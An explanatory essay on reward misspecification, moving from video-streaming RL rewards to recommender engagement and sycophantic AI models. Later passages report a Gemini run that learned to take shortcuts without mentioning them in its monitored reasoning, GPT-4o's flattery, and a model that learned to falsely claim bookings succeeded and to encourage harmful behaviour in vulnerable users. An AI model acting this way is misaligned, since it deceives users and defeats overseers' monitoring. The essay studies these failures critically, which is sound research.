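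The PPO players had enough information to avoid most stalls but lacked a good rule for using it. Greedy-8 has no more information than they do, and it hardly ever stalls. It uses the download speeds of the last eight segments, which a PPO player can work out from its last eight observations. Limited information may still have hindered learning, because a PPO player's reward depends on three viewers it cannot observe, which makes it hard to tell which of its own actions helped.

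Avoiding stalls while also keeping the four viewers equal may require more. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, trained agents on a weighted sum of total utility and a fairness term based on the variance between agents. Unlike the video players, these agents received information about how they compared with the others, and a central program allocated the resources. In one game, four agents competed for a job that only one could hold at a time. With a fairness weight of 0.2, they earned about 96 points in total, and the worst-off agent got about 22, close to an equal share. An earlier method earned 99.9 points but left at least one agent with nothing. The game is much simpler than streaming, but it shows that agents trained on a weighted sum can become more equal without losing much total utility.

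## Why changing the coefficient or adding a penalty may not help

When trained players keep freezing, a designer can raise α so that quality counts for more, or make the stall penalty steeper, and train again. Weil and colleagues advise against both. There are four arguments against retuning: new weights correct only one kind of fault, the right weights change with the network, agents can exploit a penalty like any other part of a reward, and a designer who trusts the quality formula has no good reason to alter it. Some evidence supports each argument, but engineers at Facebook have retuned a streaming reward and got a better video player.

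### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards by what the designer got wrong. In *misweighting*, the reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with the wrong measure uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets without noticing.

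"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" reports experiments with nine faulty rewards in four simulations, which covered road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Each faulty reward was paired with a "true" one. Agents with neural networks of very different sizes were trained on the faulty reward and scored on the true one.

In the best-known case, an agent controls a few of the cars on a highway with an on-ramp, and the rest drive as people do. The true reward favours short journeys with little acceleration. The faulty reward replaces journey time with average speed, which seems reasonable because people usually get home sooner when traffic moves faster. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the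 highway traffic no longer had to make room for them. This raised the average speed but left the people on the ramp stuck.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more is waiting on a ramp to join them. If it merges and everyone slows to 28, the average speed is 28. If it stays on the ramp, the average is higher, at 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. The only other term in the reward is a penalty for acceleration, and raising it would not help, because a parked car does not accelerate.

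The table counts the cases in which larger networks earned less of the true reward.

| Fault | Example | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed in place of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the on-ramp | 1 of 1 |

By this count, the fault that new weights can fix also did the least harm. But nine hand-built cases are too few to settle the matter, and the damage from a wrong weight presumably depends on how wrong it is. The count also leaves out a bad result in Riverraid, where an agent had too small a penalty for jerky movement and its true reward rose at first, then fell as training went on. The table lists that case as harmless because larger networks did not make the result worse.

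A wrong measure can also be harmless. In another version of Riverraid, the agents earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and scored more because the game gives points for passing checkpoints.

Some cases that Pan and colleagues class as wrong measures are closer to missing measures. The reward for their COVID-19 agent balanced public health against the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions early, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but would probably have been unpopular. Leaving out a quantity is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a new penalty could repair this reward if someone found a way to measure political cost. Changing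 the weights can't repair a reward that uses average speed in place of journey time, because no weight turns one into the other.

The streaming reward αQoE + (1 − α)F arguably has all three faults. If the only problem is that fairness has too much weight, raising α is the right fix. But F measures equality regardless of quality, so it is the wrong measure for a designer who wants everyone to have a watchable picture. Each player's QoE term also covers only its own viewer, so a player loses little reward when it freezes the other three screens. Raising α reduces the effect of the fault in F but removes it only at α = 1, where the reward no longer includes fairness.

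### Whether any proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values cleaning each room at 1 point. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it is not hackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

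Wrong weights can be harmless in the same way. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room under both scores, so the proxy is safe. If the kitchen is really worth 3 points instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, which are really worth 2.5 points together, above the kitchen alone.

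This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and kitchen but cleans the bedroom on only nine days in ten. It averages 1.9 points on the proxy that ignores the kitchen and 2.9 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning the attic and bedroom every day and never the kitchen, the proxy rises to 2 but the true reward falls to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The same holds when only policies that come close to the best proxy score are considered. The streaming players choose bitrates at random with learned probabilities, so this strict result applies to them.

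The theorem implies that tuning α cannot guarantee a good outcome, though it may still produce one. If quality and fairness conflict, even a tiny error in α makes the reward hackable, because the reward will then rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They recommend validating a trained policy before using it, which applies equally after retuning α.

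### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

One kind of added penalty can limit the damage from a wrong measure. *Correlated Proxies* notes that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed tracks journey time when people drive normally. The correlation breaks down when an agent reaches situations that almost never occur in normal driving, such as a car waiting on a ramp forever. The paper therefore subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from that of an ordinary *base policy*.

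It also proves a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)] / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. D measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there, and is 0 when the two policies behave identically.

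Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9 = 0.63 standard deviations. If D is 10, this lower bound is −0.42, so the true reward may have fallen. Whether a given gain on the proxy can be trusted therefore depends on how unusual the behaviour behind it is.

In the highway simulation, the penalty worked well. The table shows the true reward, where a number closer to zero is better.

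| Agent | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, which drives like a person | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The agent did better than the base policy and almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even though the faulty measure stayed in its reward. This is strong evidence that a faulty measure doesn't always have to be replaced.

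But the form of the penalty matters. A common method, which compares only the probabilities of individual actions, did not improve on the base policy in the simulations of insulin dosing and pandemic control. An insulin program can give slightly too little at every step, so that each dose looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the agent reached prevented this. Similarly, in streaming, a run of bitrates that are each slightly too high can empty a buffer.

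The penalty also has its own coefficient. The results above use whichever of several values gave the best true reward. The paper's theory suggests where to start the search, but a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have less information for choosing a value. For streaming, a natural base policy would be Greedy-8, the hand-written rule that almost never stalls.

### The right weight depends on the network

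Weil and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the reward weights to get behaviour that looks better is counterproductive, because the result will probably depend on the connections used in training. Their agents avoided stalls on fast, steady connections at every α they tried, but stalled on the other connections.

A simple calculation shows how the link can change the α a designer needs. Suppose that smooth playback gives a household the same score, s, for average quality and for fairness. The average reward of its players is then s, whatever the value of α. If all the screens freeze, quality is about 0 and fairness about 1, so the reward is 1 − α. Smooth playback wins only if

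α > 1 − s

The slowest links can carry little more than the four devices' lowest bitrates. At those bitrates, smooth playback s is 0.55 and α has to be above 0.45. On a link where s reaches 0.85, the average for Greedy-8, α only has to be above 0.15.

Setting α to 0.5 would satisfy both limits, but it would also give fairness less weight on the better links, where the operator may have had no reason to reduce it. The limits also compare only two behaviors, and the agents trained at 0.5 and 0.75 still stalled.

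Strongly fluctuating connections were rare in Weil and colleagues' traces before they balanced the five classes of connection. Someone who tuned α on the unbalanced traces could find a value that looked good on average and still know little about its effect on those connections.

Whether a coefficient works depends on the agent as well as the streaming network. In the highway simulation, the same faulty reward led small neural networks to merge cars sensibly and large ones to block the ramps, with an abrupt change between the two. Pan and colleagues found four such shifts among their nine cases. A coefficient that works for one streaming agent may therefore fail for a better-trained one that finds a way to gain reward by letting the video freeze.

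In mobile phone networks, an agent can be very sensitive to a small change in weights. Eskandarpour and Soleimani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS Aware Load Balancing*, trained an agent to spread phones across neighbouring base stations. The agent makes a station more or less attractive to phones near the edge of its coverage, so that some of them switch stations, which is called a *handover*. Its reward is a weighted sum of six scores for data delivered, fairness, delay, variation in delay, lost data and handovers.

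The handover score had a weight of 0.05. When Eskandarpour and Soleimani doubled that weight and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1, it rose to about 0.095. The new agent caused the fewest handovers of all the versions they tested, but delay and data loss rose and fairness fell. It too often left phones on crowded stations when moving them would have helped.

This experiment used the same simulated conditions for both sets of weights, so it does not show that the best weight changes with the network. But it suggests why the best weight might change. Avoiding handovers should do little harm when every station has spare capacity, and much more when one is overloaded and its neighbour is not.

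Further tests with more phones are also inconclusive. Eskandarpour and Soleimani had accepted only weights that kept average data loss at or below 5 percent. The trained agent lost 4.9 percent in the standard scenario of 45 phones, 5.5 percent with 50 phones, and 22.7 percent with 500. They did not search for new weights at these higher numbers, and with 500 phones perhaps no weights could have met the limit. The agent still lost less data than a rival learning method at every number of phones tested, so fixed weights can evidently remain useful outside the conditions they were chosen for, even if they are no longer the best.

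### When a heavier stall penalty backfires

If α is hard to set, a designer might leave it alone and penalize stalls more. Weil and colleagues had already tried to penalize stalls heavily by setting λ, the coefficient in the stall factor e^(−λT), to 10. A half-second stall then removes nearly all of a segment's score, so a five-second stall can hardly lower it further.

Increasing the coefficient makes this worse. The table compares three values of λ.

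| λ | Score left after 0.1 seconds | Score left after 0.5 seconds | Extra loss if a 0.5-second stall lasts 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 37% | 23% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The last column is a share of the segment's full score. A player has a strong incentive to end a half-second stall quickly when λ is 2, but practically none when λ is 20.

Once a stall has lasted T seconds, further stalling reduces the reward at a rate of λe^(−λT) per second. This rate is largest when λ = 1/T, so raising the coefficient λ above that value weakens the incentive to keep the stall short. For a half-second stall, the rate peaks at λ = 2, far below the value in the study.

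A high λ still discourages a player from letting a stall begin, because it heavily penalizes the first few hundredths of a second. But players cannot prevent every stall. When the link slows in the middle of a download, a player in this environment has to wait for the segment to finish. The penalty is weakest for what the player does next, which affects how long the freezing continues.

The fairness index adds a more serious problem. Take the four devices at their lowest bitrates again, with an average quality of 0.55 and an F of 0.55, and suppose that equal stalls reduce every score to a fraction k of its original value. The average quality falls to 0.55k. The gaps between the viewers shrink by the same factor, so F rises to 1 − 0.45k. At α = 0.25, the average reward is

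0.25 × 0.55k + 0.75 × (1 − 0.45k) = 0.75 − 0.2k

Without stalls, k is 1 and the reward is 0.55. If every segment arrives 0.1 seconds late and λ is 10, k is 0.37 and the reward is 0.68. Doubling λ to 20 makes the stall penalty twice as steep and lowers k to 0.14, but the reward for players that stall together rises to 0.72.

At α = 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.5 + 0.05k, so stalling no longer raises the reward and a steeper penalty at least discourages it. But even a complete freeze lowers the reward by only 0.05 per segment. Whether a stall penalty works therefore depends on α, and a designer who tunes the two separately can easily misjudge both.

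This fault is in one formula and does not show that penalties fail in general. The linear penalty used to train Pensieve subtracts the same amount for every second of stalling, so a long stall always lowers the reward more than a short one. But switching to it would change the shape of the measure, not just a coefficient, and Pensieve still stalled for a long time in the satellite simulations when the reward for higher bitrates outweighed the penalty. In the mobile network experiments, one penalty clearly helped. When Eskandarpour and Soleimani removed the penalty for abrupt changes in the stations' attractiveness, the agent caused more handovers and the delays became less regular.

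### Penalising what a model writes

A penalty can also replace one bad behaviour with another that is harder to see. For instance, the streaming agents trained at a higher α stalled less during playback but took longer to start.

Google had a similar experience with a language model. Such models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to check whether a model solved a task properly or took a shortcut that only satisfies the grader. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

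Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away.

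If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1), while mentioned ones fell by only about 10 percent.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, although this compares only two runs. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

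One could argue that this penalty had the wrong target, because it reduced talk about shortcuts when the goal was to reduce the shortcuts themselves. Penalizing the shortcuts directly might have worked better, but it would have required a way to detect them that didn't depend on the model's own account. Stalls in video playback are easier to detect because the player's software records every one.

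### Whether to alter a formula that is right

Weil and colleagues make another argument, which holds whatever the details of the penalty. Having noticed the long waits before playback, they consider raising the start-up coefficient, which might help. But they object that if the QoE formula correctly represents what viewers feel, designers should not change it just to get better agents. For example, if viewers mind a two-second wait at the start much less than a two-second freeze in the middle, a formula that treats the two alike is less accurate, regardless of how agents trained on it behave.

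Alternatively, the formula may understate how much viewers dislike the start-up delay. If so, it should change, but the new coefficient should be based on viewers' ratings. A designer who keeps adjusting the coefficient until the agents look reasonable may end up with a formula that suits one training method on one set of links but poorly reflects viewers' preferences.

This argument is persuasive for the coefficients inside the QoE formula but weaker for α. The stall coefficient is partly a claim about how people react to a frozen picture, which researchers can test. α sets the balance between one viewer's quality and equality among several, and an operator can choose a different balance without implying anything about how viewers feel. The results also give a reason to suspect α more than the QoE formula. Average QoE alone ranks Greedy-8 well above the trained agents, and the heavily weighted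 fairness term reverses the order.

The dilemma also assumes that an agent is trained and judged with the same formula. If the QoE formula is an accurate measure but agents learn badly from it, the designer can train on an altered version and keep the original for the final comparison.

Many engineers adjust reward weights until the system performs well. Eskandarpour and Soleimani chose their six weights by training an agent for each of many combinations. They discarded every combination whose agent had an average delay above 25 milliseconds or lost more than 5 percent of the data. They then removed any agent that another matched or beat on all six scores, and picked the one whose scores were closest to the best achieved on each. They chose the weights only to produce an agent that did well on these measurements, not to estimate how much phone users dislike delay.

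### How Facebook retuned a reward

The strongest counterexample to the case against retuning comes from Facebook's week-long trial of ABRL, a learning system meant to beat the existing bitrate algorithm on both picture quality and stalling. That goal did not specify how much quality a second of stalling was worth, so Mao and colleagues concluded that nobody could set the weights in advance.

The reward for each segment was

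w₁ × (bitrate)^v₁ − w₂ × (stall time)^v₂ + w₃ × (1 if playback stalled, otherwise 0)

The engineers could set three weights and two exponents. The exponents let them change the shape of the reward as well as its balance. If v₂ is above 1, for example, each extra second of stalling is penalized more than the one before, whereas in the exponential formula it is penalized less.

For each combination of the five numbers, the engineers trained an agent from scratch and measured its average picture quality and stall rate on connections not used in training. They ignored the return when comparing agents and looked for the highest quality among those whose stall rate was at most 5 percent worse than the existing algorithm's. Such a limit is a *constraint*, because higher quality cannot make up for exceeding it.

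Training an agent is slow, so the engineers could not try every combination. They used *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict how untried settings would perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The method then tests the settings that seem most likely to bring an improvement. Because training involves chance, the engineers trained several agents with the same settings and gave the method an estimate of the random variation.

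The search began with 64 random combinations and found the best available trade-offs within three rounds. Far more combinations improved picture quality than reduced stalling, and only a few did both. A designer who tried three or four settings by hand could easily have missed them. From the few that did both, the engineers chose the policies that reduced stalling the most.

They then replaced the neural network with a simple formula with three adjustable numbers, which picks a bitrate from the predicted connection speed and the buffer level. In simulation, this raised the average stall rate by 0.8 percent and the 95th-percentile stall rate, which reflects the worst-affected sessions, by 8.9 percent, but the engineers could read the formula and check it before using it.

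The live trial compared this simplified policy with the existing algorithm.

| Measure | Change in the live trial |
|---|---|
| Average bitrate | 1.6% higher |
| Stall rate | 0.4% lower |
| Time viewers spent watching | 0.2% longer |
| Average bitrate on slow connections | 5.9% higher |
| Stalls on slow connections | 2.4% fewer |

The evidence is strongest for bitrate, where the improvement was statistically clear on every day of the week. The stall rate was similar to or lower than the existing algorithm's each day. These changes are small, but the existing algorithm was already carefully tuned, and on a service of that size even a small reduction in stalling saves years of waiting every day.

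The results on slow connections, below 500 kilobits per second, weaken the claim that weights have to change with the network. One policy, trained with one setting of the reward, improved both measures on both slow and fast connections. It could do so partly because it observes the predicted speed and can adapt its behavior to the connection.

Several features of the problem made it suitable for retuning. The reward already contained the quantities the engineers cared about, so they mainly had to correct its weights. Each agent served one viewer, and no fairness term rewarded it for making other people's video worse. Mao and colleagues also report that "small changes to the reward function will result in small changes" in performance, which allows a statistical model to predict how untried settings will perform. The sudden shifts on the simulated highway would have made such predictions much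 less reliable.

Facebook also had resources that most researchers lack. It had more than 100,000 recordings of real viewing sessions to use in its simulator, and it could train agents repeatedly and run live trials to catch policies that only looked good in simulation. It could also use its existing algorithm as a standard for deciding how much stalling was unacceptable.

A similar search might work for the household with four screens. It could vary α and the penalties together, reject any agent that stalls more than Greedy-8, and choose the best of the rest on quality and fairness. Weil and colleagues tried three values of α and did not change the stall penalties, so their experiments do not rule out a combination that works. Large differences between training runs that use the same reward would complicate the search. It could also miss good compromises that no choice of fixed weights would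 produce.

Even a successful search may not improve viewers' experience if the outcomes it measures are poor indicators of that experience. Facebook reported the improvement in picture quality as a rise in bitrate, but the trial on Puffer had shown that a higher bitrate does not reliably mean a better picture. The 0.2 percent increase in viewing time is some independent evidence that viewers benefited, but it is weak.

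## Clicks and approval as measures of experience in recommenders and AI assistants

A video player records every stall, so a designer can at least check how often the picture froze. Social media feeds and chatbots have no comparable record of the user's experience, so designers tend to reward what users do, or how users rate the result, and treat it as a measure of what people want. But people may click as often on posts that waste their evening as on posts that improve it, and they may thank an assistant for bad advice.

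User preferences can mean three different things. *Momentary preferences* show in what people choose on the spot, such as tapping on the next video. *Rated preferences* show in the scores they give when asked, such as a thumbs-up. *Reflective preferences* are what they would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts. Someone might watch short videos until two in the morning, tap "like" on most of them, and regret the whole evening at breakfast. A reward for either viewing time or likes would count that evening as a success.

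### How longer sessions can leave a user worse off

A platform can harm its users by maximising engagement even if it only wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them. The guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

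Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item whenever it appeals. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform, but during a visit it can leave only when system 1 doesn't want to continue. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

Each item has an average value of v to system 2, and consuming it costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but system 1 carries on with probability p each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. On average,

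items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the items the user consumed after that. If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish, with v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.9.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
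|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement doubles as the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only p, engagement is always highest where the user gains nothing from visiting.

Better content can produce the same session length. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.95, sessions again average 20 items, but the benefit is 20 instead of 0. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the two cases. Content that is harder to put down is often also more valuable. If v in this example rises from 2 to 2 + p, the user's benefit increases until sessions reach about 12 items, then falls to 0 at about 30 items, where engagement peaks.

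These results depend on judging users' welfare by system 2's preferences, and someone who enjoys the extra videos might object that this enjoyment is worth something. The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes users can foresee how much a visit will benefit them. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep visiting a platform that makes them worse off.

### Facebook's points for reactions

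Facebook ranks the posts in each user's feed by a score that gives some kinds of engagement more points than others. In 2016 it added five emoji reactions to the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, the formula counted each of these reactions as five likes. Facebook's reasoning was that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, an employee warned that this could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

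Critics thought the Washington Post's report overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all five reactions had the higher weight. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so love contributed about 26 times as many points. This is a fair correction to the headline, but site-wide totals don't determine which of two posts ranks higher, because a signal's effective weight depends on how much it varies between the posts. For a post that mostly makes people angry, five points per reaction instead of one can make a large difference.

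In 2018 Facebook's researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that lowering the weight given to angry reactions limited the spread of such posts, and that surveys showed people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. The company eventually cut the weight to zero. This had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a summary of the Post's report.

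Retuning a coefficient seems to have worked here. The angry reaction had too much weight, a case of misweighting, and removing that weight reduced a specific harm with no apparent downside for the company, though these accounts do not give the size of the improvement. The other signals in the score still measured engagement, so the score still did not measure what users would endorse on reflection.

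Other parts of the formula had more extreme weights. Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times more heavily than other posts until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when it capped the multiplier at 60. One of its penalties had little effect on the most popular posts, because there was no limit to the points they could collect.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Outsiders can rarely compare a feed's ranking with its users' own judgements. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order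 and asked about each tweet, including whether the participant wanted to see more like it.

The table gives the differences between the algorithm's selection and the latest tweets, in standard deviations of the answers for the latest tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
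| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments showed that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users valued the tweets it selected only slightly more than the latest tweets, and they valued the political tweets it selected less than the latest political tweets. The algorithm was therefore better at predicting what people would engage with than what they would say they wanted.

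For each person, Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets by that person's answers about what they wanted to see. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want to see may therefore give them a feed that is more pleasant but challenges them less, which they might not endorse on reflection.

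The study covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also cannot show lasting effects on political attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm did not significantly affect political hostility over a period of up to three months.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and trace the feed's misalignment to tensions in engagement itself.

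### The GPT-4o update

AI assistants often learn from ratings as well as user behaviour. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer the language model writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

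On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. One of several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning that the model tries to please users rather than give them honest or useful advice. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

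Adding a signal can have this effect even if nobody changes the existing weights. As an illustration, suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.78. If they have a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.87 to 0.85. OpenAI's posts give neither the real weights nor the results of a training run without the new signal, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

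The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at earning a thumbs-up. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

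The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

### Why people approve of bad advice

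Experiments support the idea that ratings can favour sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Some talked to a version that affirmed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest talked to a less affirming one. Those who used the sycophantic version were afterwards 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

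The experiment measured what people intended to do and didn't track whether they later apologised. Nobody could check who had been at fault. But a second experiment, which used invented conflicts in which other people had judged the user to be wrong, found larger effects on conviction and willingness to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

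People also choose agreeable assistants when they can compare them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

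More flattery does not always earn more approval, and its harm can be hard to detect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same assistant. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test with factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the answers. The accuracy-first version still got 81.9 percent right, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 percent for the strongly agreeable one.

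Participants nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The agreeable versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their policy opinions or in how well they wrote emails with the assistant's help. Each version had only about 50 users in each of these two studies, so moderate differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

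In real conversations, users' ratings can differ from what they would think on reflection. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to look for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

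Ratings were much lower than average when users sent a message that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Interactions in which users had adopted false beliefs had above-average ratings, and most of those users showed no regret. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore help identify harms that users recognise, but a thumbs-up is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

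This comparison does not show how the same users would have rated better answers. Also, instead of training on raw ratings, companies often use a *preference model*, which learns from people's judgements to predict which answer they would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, did not change the rate of harmful answers much. The preference model was thus less biased than the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

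### Training a model on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn if it were trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

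In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Another setting resembled therapy. In one version, only 2 percent of the simulated users approved when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users would hide this harm, as it can hide long stalls.

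Two remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, it led the assistant to stop lying that bookings had succeeded and start discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect.

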